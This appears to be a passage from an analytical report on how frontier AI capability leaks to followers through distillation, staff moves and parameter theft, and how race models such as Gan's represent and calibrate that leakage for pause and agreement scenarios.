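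Little is known about how often model parameters are stolen. The best-known leaks came from people with legitimate access. In 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers, and in 2024 an employee of a Mistral customer leaked one of Mistral's older models. Neither model was at the frontier. Linwei Ding's conviction concerned chips and data centres, and no leading developer appears to have confirmed the theft of a frontier model's parameters.

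The rate of theft could be fairly high even if no cases have been confirmed. If five leading developers went four years without a theft, a standard rule of thumb for those 20 developer-years puts the 95 percent upper limit at 3/20, or 15 percent a year for each developer. If only half of all thefts became public, the limit would be 30 percent. The true rate could be close to zero, but it could also rise, since more capable models are more worth stealing.

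### If the leader slowed

Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 177 days behind. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that for anyone deciding whether American companies should slow down, the current gap matters less than what the gap would be if they did. That gap cannot be inferred from the 93-day lag, because a follower's calendar lag does not determine its catch-up time.

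They single out distillation because it plausibly contributes a lot and is relatively easy to fix. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a related argument in April (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). He thought the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as companies got better at detecting distillation. Parrack puts less weight on the lead in months, because if the real American advantage is nine times the computing power, the United States could give up some of its lead and later recover it.

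If distillation is the main channel, followers should take longer to match a model that the leader withholds than an equally difficult model that anyone can query. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so followers had little chance to collect its answers in bulk. The projected lag of 11 months for Mythos Preview, compared with five for Kimi K3, fits this prediction. But the 11 months are a forecast, and Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance that would have taken longer to match anyway.

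Tighter access to public models is another test, and one may already be under way. In December, a commentary in 钛媒体 observed that American companies were trying to limit the spread of their models' capabilities, which forces followers to rely more on their own computing power, data and methods. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, had meanwhile dropped to 12th place on the Artificial Analysis index. The drop is hard to interpret. It would be expected if distillation had been keeping Chinese models competitive, but the index changed in late October, and the same model ranked fourth on the previous version. The commentary also offers a rival explanation, that the leaders now use their own models to speed up their research.

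Comparing followers that had relied on a leader to different degrees would help. If Anthropic's figures are right, cutting off access to Claude should have hurt MiniMax much more than DeepSeek. But there are only three companies, all buying chips and hiring at the same time, so only a large difference could be attributed to access.

A follower could estimate how much distillation helps it by training the same base model twice, once with the leader's outputs and once without. Suppose the first version matched the leader's models from seven months earlier and the second matched those from 12 months earlier. Distillation would then have shortened the follower's lag by five months. If the leader halted development, the follower wouldn't lose this benefit immediately, because it could still learn from the last public model. It would lose the benefit sooner if the leader kept advancing but stopped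 releasing its models.

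## How race models represent leakage

A modeller has to express leakage as an equation to predict how followers would respond if a leader slowed down or tightened its security. Economists have used at least three forms of equation, and modelling theft requires a fourth. Each form takes a different kind of number as input.

| Form | Equation | Unit | Meaning | Measurement that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
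| Spillover share, β | benefit = own research + β × rival's research | None, a share from 0 to 1 | What a rival's research is worth compared with the firm's own | Imitation cost ratio, corrected for falling costs |
| Imitation hazard, h | rate of catching up = x + h | Per year | How often imitation alone would bring the follower level | Waiting times, including followers that have not yet caught up |
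| Diffusion rate, δ | follower's speed = a + δ × gap | Per month | Share of the gap that borrowed knowledge closes each month | The follower's speed at several different gaps |
| Theft jump, p and s | new gap = (1 − s) × old gap, with probability p | p per year, s a share | How likely a theft is, and how much of the gap it closes | Counts of thefts, and what the thieves took |

### The spillover share

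d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, describe two firms that first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Firm i's cost of making one unit is

A − xᵢ − βxⱼ

where A is the cost without any research, xᵢ is the firm's own research and xⱼ is its rival's. If A is 100, the firm does 10 units of research, its rival does 20 and β is 0.35, the cost falls by 10 + 7, to 83. The model has no delay, because each firm benefits from the other's research at once.

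A cost ratio of ι implies β = 1 − ι only if the share of cost that the follower saves equals the share of knowledge it receives. Mansfield's average ratio of 0.65 would then give a β of 0.35. But the two shares differ even in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, where the cost of research rises with the square of the amount. In that model, a follower that receives 35 percent of the leader's knowledge and does the other 65 percent of the research itself pays 0.65², or 42 percent, of the leader's cost. A follower that pays 65 percent of the leader's cost must be doing √0.65, or 81 percent, of the research, which makes β 0.19.

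Adjusting for falling costs lowers the estimate of β again. In the hypothetical case from the first section, this adjustment raised the ratio from 0.65 to 0.81. The simple rule then gives a β of 0.19, and the square-root version gives 0.10. The observed ratio of 0.65 is therefore compatible with any β from 0.10 to 0.35.

The two numbers also describe different costs, since β lowers the cost of making a product while ι compares the costs of developing one. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin offer one way to connect them, by suggesting that a firm can imitate its rival's successful inventions for less than it would spend inventing them itself. The finding that a firm learns a third as much from a memory chip made by a rival as from one of its own is already a β of 0.33 and needs no conversion, though it concerns production experience rather than research.

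A modeller who entered the cost ratio itself as β would get some results badly wrong. When the firms act separately, each one's research is

x = m(2 − β) / (4.5k − (2 − β)(1 + β))

where m is the market's profit margin before any research and k measures how expensive research is relative to the size of the market. The bottom line is the same for a β of 0.35 and one of 0.65, so research is 1.35/1.65 as large at 0.65, or 18 percent lower. The direction of another result changes too. Firms that set their research jointly do more of it than separate firms if β is above 0.5, and less if it is below. With 0.65 in place of 0.35, the model would wrongly predict that a research agreement leads to more research.

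### The imitation hazard

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models catching up as a random event. The follower catches up at a rate of x + h a year, where x comes from its own research and h is the ease of imitation. One success closes the whole gap, however far ahead the leader is.

The average wait, W, is 1/(x + h) years, so h = 1/W − x. h equals 1/W only if the follower does no useful research of its own.

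| Average wait | h if imitation does everything | Assumed wait without imitation | h after subtracting own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.67 a year | 36 months | 0.33 a year |
| 4 months | 3.0 a year | 6 months | 1.0 a year |

Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, and DeepSeek took four months to release a rival to o1, but these are single cases rather than averages. If the chance of catching up is constant over time, one observed wait of four months is compatible with an average wait of about one month to 13 years (a 95 percent interval).

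Surveys can give better estimates because they also count products that nobody has copied. Mansfield's finding that rivals imitated 60 percent of successful patented innovations within four years implies an imitation rate of 0.23 a year, or an average wait of 4.4 years. That is the rate for the first imitator among all rivals, so the rate for any particular follower would be lower.

A constant rate also allows impossibly fast copies. At a rate of 3.0 a year, the follower has a 53 percent chance of catching up within three months, which is about how long it needs for a new training run. For AI, a fixed delay of three months followed by a random wait averaging one month would be more realistic, with the same four-month average.

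Aghion and colleagues find that a little imitation usually speeds up progress and a lot of it slows progress down. Firms do the most research when they are level, because each wants to escape competition with the other, and imitation brings them level more often. But imitation also shortens how long a leader can profit from being ahead. The table uses the simplest version of their model, in which a leader can be at most one step ahead and does no research while it leads. It assumes a 5 percent interest rate and profit gains of 1 for taking the lead and 0.5 for drawing level, measured relative to the cost of research.

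| h per year | Research by each firm when level | Research by the follower | Advances at the frontier per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.37 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 3.0 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

With these inputs, the frontier advances faster with moderate imitation than with none, and more slowly with rapid imitation. The example also shows that setting h = 1/W makes the follower catch up too soon. Setting h to 0.67 was supposed to reproduce an 18-month wait, but the follower's own research adds 0.48, so it catches up after about 10 months on average.

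### The diffusion rate

The diffusion rate treats catching up as gradual. In its simplest form,

follower's speed = a + δ × (F − F_B)

where F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's. Gan lets the follower's own research grow with its computing power and capability, but keeps δ constant. Because borrowing fades as the gap shrinks, diffusion alone would never quite close it.

To measure δ, a researcher would need the follower's speed at two or more gaps. Suppose the follower gains 1.5 points a month when it is 10 points behind and 1.1 when it is six behind. If the speed it gets from its own research, *a*, has not changed, δ is 0.4/4, or 10 percent a month, and *a* is 0.5. In practice *a* is unlikely to stay constant, because followers keep buying chips. If it rose to 0.7 between the two measurements, the same δ would give speeds of 1.5 and 1.3, and the calculation would put δ at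 5 percent a month.

Two features of the equation look doubtful for AI. First, the borrowed part does not depend on the follower's resources, so a follower with hardly any chips would still close a tenth of the gap every month. A modeller could fix this by making δ rise with the follower's research budget. Second, the follower stops borrowing once it is ahead, and the former leader does not start, although leading laboratories do copy from followers.

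A larger difference from the two older models is that Gan sets the follower's research programme in advance. In the older models, firms choose how much research to do, and leakage changes that choice. In Gan's model, a cut in δ slows the follower's borrowing but never leads it to spend more on its own research.

### The theft jump

To represent a theft, a race model needs two numbers, the theft's probability and the share of the gap between leader and follower that it closes. That share can be below 1, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that operations less ambitious than stealing an AI model's parameters could still erase a substantial part of a leader's lead.

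Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead, the chance of a theft is 15 percent a year, and a theft closes half the gap. The leader then loses either five points or none, and its expected loss is 0.75 points a year. If it needs a lead of eight points to slow down safely, it has a 15 percent chance of losing that option during the year. A model that spread the expected loss over the year, by adding about 0.6 percentage points a month to δ, would miss this risk.

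If thefts can recur at a constant rate and always close the whole gap, the jump is equivalent to an imitation hazard. Modeling the jump separately is useful when a theft closes only part of the gap, or when ordinary diffusion resumes after a single theft.

### Why the numbers do not transfer

The value 0.35 would mean something different in each equation. As a spillover share, it makes a rival's research worth 35 percent of the firm's own. As a monthly diffusion rate, it means a follower halves its gap to a halted leader in two months. As a yearly imitation hazard, it gives an average wait of 34 months. As a theft probability, it implies a theft roughly every three years. A cost ratio doesn't measure time, so it can't be converted to a monthly or yearly rate without further data.

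The imitation hazard and the diffusion rate are both rates, and if the follower does no research of its own, the same monthly value gives the same average gap. An 18-month wait corresponds to 5.6 percent a month in either form. But the two forms predict very different outcomes. Eighteen months after the leader halts, diffusion has closed 63 percent of the gap for certain, while the hazard gives a 63 percent chance that the follower has closed all of it and a 37 percent chance that it has closed none. The difference matters a good deal to a government deciding how long its companies can safely pause.

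### What AI race models have assumed

Most formal models of AI races leave out leakage. In the best-known early model, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, each team draws a capability at random and chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Teams may learn how capable their rivals are, but they cannot use that knowledge to become more capable. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes this model as a static race, which means it has no time dimension in which a lag could occur.

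Fudenberg and Koh's own model does include time. Two firms advance at the same fixed speed until each decides to stop, and neither copies the other. A firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay, at a rate written ω. This rate measures how quickly information arrives, although it resembles an imitation hazard. Mansfield's estimate that rivals learn of development decisions within 12 to 18 months would give an ω of 0.67 to 1.0 a year. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing until disaster can be an equilibrium if news travels slowly enough, because a firm that stops cannot count on its rival noticing in time.

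In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's capability is the sum of its own past development. A follower can catch up only while the leader is moving more slowly, and if the leader stops, the follower closes the gap at its own full speed. This in effect assumes that all of the follower's progress comes from its own research.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the two extremes of leakage. In the baseline, a laboratory's progress depends only on its own research. Three racing laboratories then take 18 months to get from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff. In the other case, every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, so all work from one shared frontier. None can get ahead, so they slow to the pace of the common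 rule.

Gan notes that real open releases are delayed, omit some private research and also reach foreign rivals. Partial sharing may speed up the race rather than slow it. In Aghion and colleagues' model, complete imitation stops progress too, but moderate imitation usually speeds it up.

| Model | Leakage term | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | None | Zero | Design of the model |
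| Fudenberg and Koh | None, but a delay in noticing that a rival has stopped | Zero | Design of the model |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | None, but a deployment lag | Zero | Design of the model |
| Gan, on competing laboratories | Full sharing in one case | Zero or complete | Assumption |
| Gan, on a leader and a follower | Diffusion rate | 10.6 percent a month | Fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments |

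Other recent models focus on different questions. According to Gan, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) show that splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources toward speed. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) study how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects risk, and Gan contrasts their approach with one that tracks diffusion over time.

Only one of the five models in the table has a leakage rate between zero and complete, and that rate comes from forecasters' judgments rather than from observed copying. Such judgments can rest on different explanations. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts China three to six months behind in its scenario, even though America has five times the computing power. It attributes the small gap to how far each country concentrates its chips in a single project, which affects the country's own research. The group's later proposal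 for pacing the American frontier gives America a similar lead, but attributes much of China's progress to American models and algorithms. A modeller could justify a δ near zero with the first explanation and a large δ with the second.

### Models in which capability is hidden at first

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a deployment lag L delays a new capability's profits, its risks and its visibility to the rival. A longer lag lets a firm that breaks an understanding with its rival build a bigger lead before the rival can respond. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can sustain a safe pace only if L is below a threshold.

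The paper does not set a value for L. The delays between training and release described earlier, 3.7 months for Mythos and about seven for GPT-4, would be reasonable values to try.

Because that model has no leakage, the lag hides capability without slowing any copying. In a model with diffusion it would do both, and the modeller would need to separate the channels:

follower's speed = a + δ₁ × (F − F_B) + δ₂ × (F_L − F_B)

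Here F_L is the leader's capability L months ago, which is the best the public can use today. The rate δ₁ covers staff moves and other leaks from inside the laboratory, and δ₂ covers distillation and anything else that requires access to the product.

Suppose a follower is 10 points behind a leader that gains 1.5 points a month. If the leader's public models lag its internal ones by 3.7 months, its best public model is 5.6 points below its best internal one and only 4.4 points ahead of the follower. If all leakage came through public models at 10 percent of the gap a month, the follower would gain 0.44 points a month from it, instead of the 1.0 implied by the full 10-point gap. With a lag of seven months, the follower would already be ahead of the best public model and would have nothing to distil.

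### Should leakage stay constant?

Keeping the diffusion rate δ constant is convenient, but it assumes that opposing changes cancel out. Laboratories are publishing less, restricting access and trying to detect distillation, which should lower δ. AI systems that can read papers, write training code and run experiments should raise it by making copying faster.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI may change the expertise needed to steal a model's parameters, but may also help developers protect them. They think the overall effect on theft depends on whether AI favours attack or defence in cybersecurity, which nobody yet knows.

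Changes in δ would take time to show up in the data. In the first section's example, the leader gains 1.5 points a month and the follower's own research adds 0.5, so the gap settles at 1/δ points, where diffusion supplies the remaining 1 point a month.

| Change in δ | Gap after 12 months | Calendar lag after 12 months | Gap eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10 percent | 10 points | 6.7 months | 10 points |
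| Better security halves it to 5 percent | 14.5 points | 9.7 months | 20 points |
| AI help with copying doubles it to 20 percent | 5.5 points | 3.6 months | 5 points |

After a year, faster copying has had about nine tenths of its eventual effect, while better security has had less than half. A security programme could therefore look disappointing in its first year even if it had halved leakage.

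In Gan's model, the follower's own research becomes ten times as productive as its models improve, while δ stays the same, so leakage matters less relative to that research for a given gap. If AI sped up copying as much as it sped up original research, δ would rise from 10.6 to 106 percent a month. The follower could then close about two thirds of the gap to a leader that had stopped advancing in a month, which is less time than a training run takes today. Copying will probably get faster, but the time needed to train and test a new model limits how far δ can rise.

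## Calibrating a race model: a worked case from 2026

Gan derived the diffusion rate of 10.6 percent a month from the AI Futures Project's judgments of China's lag and catch-up time. A simple version of the calculation is short enough to do by hand, and the result depends heavily on the catch-up time.

### From a halt to a catch-up time

Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G₀. The follower keeps advancing at a + δG, so the gap shrinks at that speed:

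dG/dt = −(a + δG)

The gap after t months is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀/a

Here u is the ratio of the follower's progress from leakage to its progress from its own research, measured at the moment of the halt. Leakage therefore supplied u/(1 + u) of its progress at that moment.

If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, its lag was the gap divided by its speed, G₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag leaves an expression in u alone:

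T*/lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

With a diffusion rate of 10 percent, u is 2 for the first section's follower, so it catches up in ln(3)/0.1, or 11.0 months, 1.65 times its lag. The ratio of catch-up time to lag is 1 with no leakage and rises without limit as leakage grows. A lag and a catch-up time together therefore determine how much of the follower's progress comes from leakage.

### What the 2026 inputs imply

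Gan solves for u using a lead of 4, 6 or 8 months, from the AI Futures Project's range, and a catch-up time of 12 months. The diffusion rate is then ln(1 + u)/12.

| Lag | Catch-up time divided by lag | u | Progress from leakage | δ per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94 percent | 23.5 percent |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80 percent | 13.3 percent |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58 percent | 7.3 percent |

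The closest follower depends most on leakage. It is only four months behind but would still need a year to catch up, so it can't be doing much research of its own.

These figures depend heavily on the 12-month catch-up time, which is a round number. With a six-month lag, a catch-up time of 10 months implies a diffusion rate of 11.3 percent and a leakage share of 68 percent, while 14 months implies a diffusion rate of 14.5 percent and a leakage share of 87 percent. The formula also assumes that the follower was keeping pace with the leader. If it was six months behind but moving at only 80 percent of the leader's speed, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion rate of 8.6 percent instead of 13.3 percent.

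Gan's full calibration no longer holds speed constant. It assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research becomes ten times as productive over the 18 months the leader takes to get from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. With a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, the model gives the 10.6 percent rate, and leakage supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

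The leakage share is almost the same as in the simple version, but the rate is lower. Because the leader has been accelerating, the gap it opened over the last six months equals 7.7 months of progress at the follower's current speed. The follower would need almost 16 months to catch up if its own research stayed constant, but because that research grows, it needs 12 months.

When Gan lengthens the 18 months to 36, the diffusion rate rises only to 11.2 percent. Gan refitted the model to the same lag and the same catch-up time, so this stability does not independently support the estimate.

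### Why the lag alone cannot fix the rate

For a follower that keeps pace at constant speed, the share of its progress that comes from leakage is the diffusion rate δ multiplied by the lag. A six-month lag is therefore compatible with any diffusion rate from zero to just under one sixth (16.7 percent) a month.

| δ per month | Progress from leakage | Lag before the halt | Catch-up time after the halt |
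|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 6 months | 6.0 months |
| 5 percent | 30 percent | 6 months | 7.1 months |
| 10 percent | 60 percent | 6 months | 9.2 months |
| 13.3 percent | 80 percent | 6 months | 12.0 months |
| 15 percent | 90 percent | 6 months | 15.4 months |
| 16 percent | 96 percent | 6 months | 20.1 months |

As long as the leader moves at a steady speed, all six followers stay exactly six months behind, so better benchmarks and more release dates would not help a researcher tell them apart. The lag still caps the diffusion rate, which cannot be above 14.3 percent for a follower that stays seven months behind.

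The 12-month catch-up time determines which row of the table applies, but the AI Futures Project shows no calculation behind this judgment, and the American frontier has never halted. The closest thing to a test came in 2026, when failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, according to Parrack. But Chinese developers could still learn from Anthropic and Google during the delay.

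Predictions about what would happen without leakage don't narrow the range much either. Anthropic suggested that closing off American models and chips might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Suppose all leakage to a follower six months behind stopped today. Two years later, its lag would be 12 months if leakage had supplied a quarter of its progress, and 24 months if leakage had supplied three quarters. Anthropic's prediction is therefore consistent with nearly any moderate estimate of leakage, even before allowing for the effect of closing off chips.

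### A check from computing power

Another way to estimate leakage is to work out how fast the follower could advance by itself. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's speed at equal capability. The model assumes that quadrupling research computing power only doubles the speed, so the follower would need 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power to reach that speed.

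That looks too low for the best Chinese laboratories. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research roughly 1.9 times as fast. The follower's own research would then run at about 53 percent of the leader's speed. The table shows the results of Gan's model for this and two other comparisons of computing power, with the lag kept at six months.

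| Leader's advantage in computing | Follower's own research, relative to leader | Progress from leakage | δ per month | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold (leading laboratories, Parrack) | 0.53 | About 25 percent | About 3 percent | About 7 months |
| 9-fold (whole countries, Parrack) | 0.33 | 53 percent | 7 percent | 8.4 months |
| 58-fold (implied by Gan's calibration) | 0.13 | 81 percent | 10.6 percent | 12 months |

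Some followers are further behind in computing than the top row suggests. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If either company stayed within six months of the leader, this method implies that its diffusion rate was at least 7 percent.

The method counts any progress that computing power doesn't explain as leakage, even if it came from the follower's own ingenuity. In Gan's model, a follower with no leakage could stay six months behind with half the leader's computing power, which is what the leader had six months earlier. A laboratory with 1/3.5 of the leader's computing power would have to use it 1.75 times as effectively to do the same. Good engineering might achieve that, so a diffusion rate of zero is hard to rule out for the strongest Chinese developers. Conversely, if Chinese researchers get less out of each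 chip than Americans do, their own research is slower than assumed in the table and leakage is larger.

So either Chinese laboratories get remarkably little from their own research, or the catch-up time is less than a year. The second explanation seems more likely, although Parrack's conversion from computing power to research speed is a rough estimate.

### Two ways to halve leakage

In Gan's model, the effect of halving the diffusion rate depends on what stays the same. The catch-up time falls from 12.0 months to 7.6 if the lag stays at six months, but rises to 14.9 if the follower's own research stays the same.

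The first result concerns a wrong estimate of how much the follower borrows. The follower's lag is already known, so if it borrows less than expected, it must be doing more research of its own, and that research continues when the leader halts. The second result concerns policy. Better security reduces how much the follower can borrow without improving its ability to do its own research.

This is why, at a given lag, more leakage can make a pause safer for the leader. A follower that relies on the leader's discoveries slows down as it runs out of things to copy. More leakage does not make the leader safer in general, because a follower with the same research ability and more leakage would be closer behind to begin with. The argument also assumes that leakage is gradual. If the follower could steal the leader's best model on the first day of the pause, the leader would have no time to pause,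 however slow the follower's own research was.

The difference matters even more for an agreement between the two countries. Gan models one in which both pause and pay for monitoring that might catch secret research. With the costs and payoffs Gan assumes, the agreement holds only while a follower that cheats would need at least 6.9 months to catch up. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the catch-up time shrinks even if both countries comply. In every row below, the follower starts six months behind.

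| δ per month | Progress from leakage | Catch-up time at start of pause | Catch-up time after 24 months of pause | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6 percent | 81 percent | 12.0 months | 5.7 months | Month 18.9 |
| 8.0 percent | 61 percent | 9.1 months | 3.6 months | Month 8.0 |
| 5.3 percent | 41 percent | 7.6 months | 2.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| 0 | None | 6.0 months | 1.7 months | Never holds |

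If the computing-power check is right and the rate is nearer 3 or 7 percent, an agreement on these terms would last a few months at most, or fail at the start. Halving the cost of monitoring would help by lowering the required catch-up time to about 3.4 months.

A leader that slows down without stopping also needs to know how much research the follower does by itself. The follower gains nothing from diffusion once it draws level, so the leader stays ahead if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's calibration, this takes 0.86 percent of the leader's computing power, compared with the 50 percent it uses for capability research at full speed. Against a follower whose own research runs at 53 percent of the leader's speed, it would take about 14 percent. One of the AI Futures Project's examples leaves companies 5 percent for capability research, plus safety research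 that might help capabilities as much as another 5 percent would. That is more than enough in Gan's calibration but too little against the stronger follower, which would eventually overtake the leader unless the leader finished first.

Being overtaken also has different consequences in the two cases. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower passes the leader during the leader's 36-month pause. The follower then has nobody to borrow from, and the leader restarts and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. A follower with strong research of its own would be much harder to catch.

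### Which cut buys more time

A small percentage cut in the follower's own research lengthens the catch-up time in proportion to the lag, while the same cut in the diffusion rate lengthens it in proportion to the catch-up time minus the lag. If the catch-up time is 12 months and the lag is six, a 10 percent cut in either adds about 0.6 months. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, cutting diffusion adds twice as much time as cutting own research when the lag is four months, and half as much when it is eight. The choice between tighter laboratory security and tighter chip controls could therefore depend on a difference of a few months in the measured lag.

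Larger cuts follow the same pattern in the full model. Cutting the follower's own research speed by 25 percent raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving diffusion raises it to 14.9 months and lets the leader pause for up to 15.2 months. In Gan's scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 29 percent with a 12-month pause to 18 percent with the longer one. Those probabilities depend on assumed risk levels, and Gan does not model what the cuts would cost or whether they are feasible.

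The two cuts may also interact. The Reuters review carried by AsiaOne describes Chinese organisations using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to offset tighter limits on chips. If that is typical, a policy that lowers *a* will also raise δ. A pause could change leakage too. The AI Futures Project's proposals would let companies keep selling their existing models, which followers could continue to distil. The proposals would also require companies to publish most of the code and results from part of their safety research.

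### Candidate values

A modeller can choose from direct measurements of the calendar lag. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023 (Hacker News, *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*). This is a better middle value than the six months in Gan's calibration, which is the midpoint of a range set by judgement.

In the table, "derived" means that someone calculated the value from other numbers, which may themselves be judgments.

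| Input | Value | Source | Channel | Status | Confidence for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio, low | 0.10 | Alibaba's Qwen3 | Distillation | Measured, for one training stage | Low |
| Cost ratio, middle | 0.65 | Mansfield's survey | All legal channels | Measured, in manufacturing | Low |
| Cost ratio, high | 1.00 | The costliest seventh of Mansfield's products | Legal channels, where imitators lack know-how | Measured, in manufacturing | Low |
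| Calendar lag, low | 4 months | Epoch AI, counting ties as matches | All channels and own research | Measured | Moderate |
| Calendar lag, middle | 7 months | Epoch AI, in Hacker News | All channels and own research | Measured | Moderate |
| Calendar lag, high | 9 months | Private tests (8–10 months); Ahmed (up to 9) | All channels and own research | Measured; Ahmed's figure is judged | Moderate |
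| Diffusion rate, low | 3 percent a month | Parrack's laboratory comparison in Gan's model | Whatever computing power does not explain | Derived | Low |
| Diffusion rate, middle | 10.6 percent a month | Gan | All gradual channels | Derived from judgments | Low |
| Diffusion rate, high | 23.5 percent a month | AI Futures Project's four-month lead and 12-month catch-up | All gradual channels | Derived from judgments | Very low |

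A modeller should treat these cost ratios as excluding the general fall in training costs, and apply that fall separately. If training costs fall fourfold a year, a follower with a ratio of 0.65 that does the work seven months after the leader pays about 29 percent of what the leader paid. Theft of a finished model should have its own entry, with a cost ratio below 0.01.

A modeller can't combine these lags and diffusion rates freely. The table gives the catch-up time that each pair implies for a follower keeping pace at constant speed.

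| Calendar lag | δ = 3 percent | δ = 10.6 percent | δ = 23.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.3 months | 5.2 months | 12 months |
| 7 months | 7.9 months | 12.8 months | Impossible |
| 9 months | 10.5 months | About 30 months | Impossible |

The impossible pairs would require leakage to supply more than 100 percent of the follower's progress. When leakage supplies nearly all of that progress, small changes in the inputs change the catch-up time substantially. With a nine-month lag, for example, lowering the diffusion rate from 10.6 to 10 percent cuts the catch-up time from about 30 months to 23.
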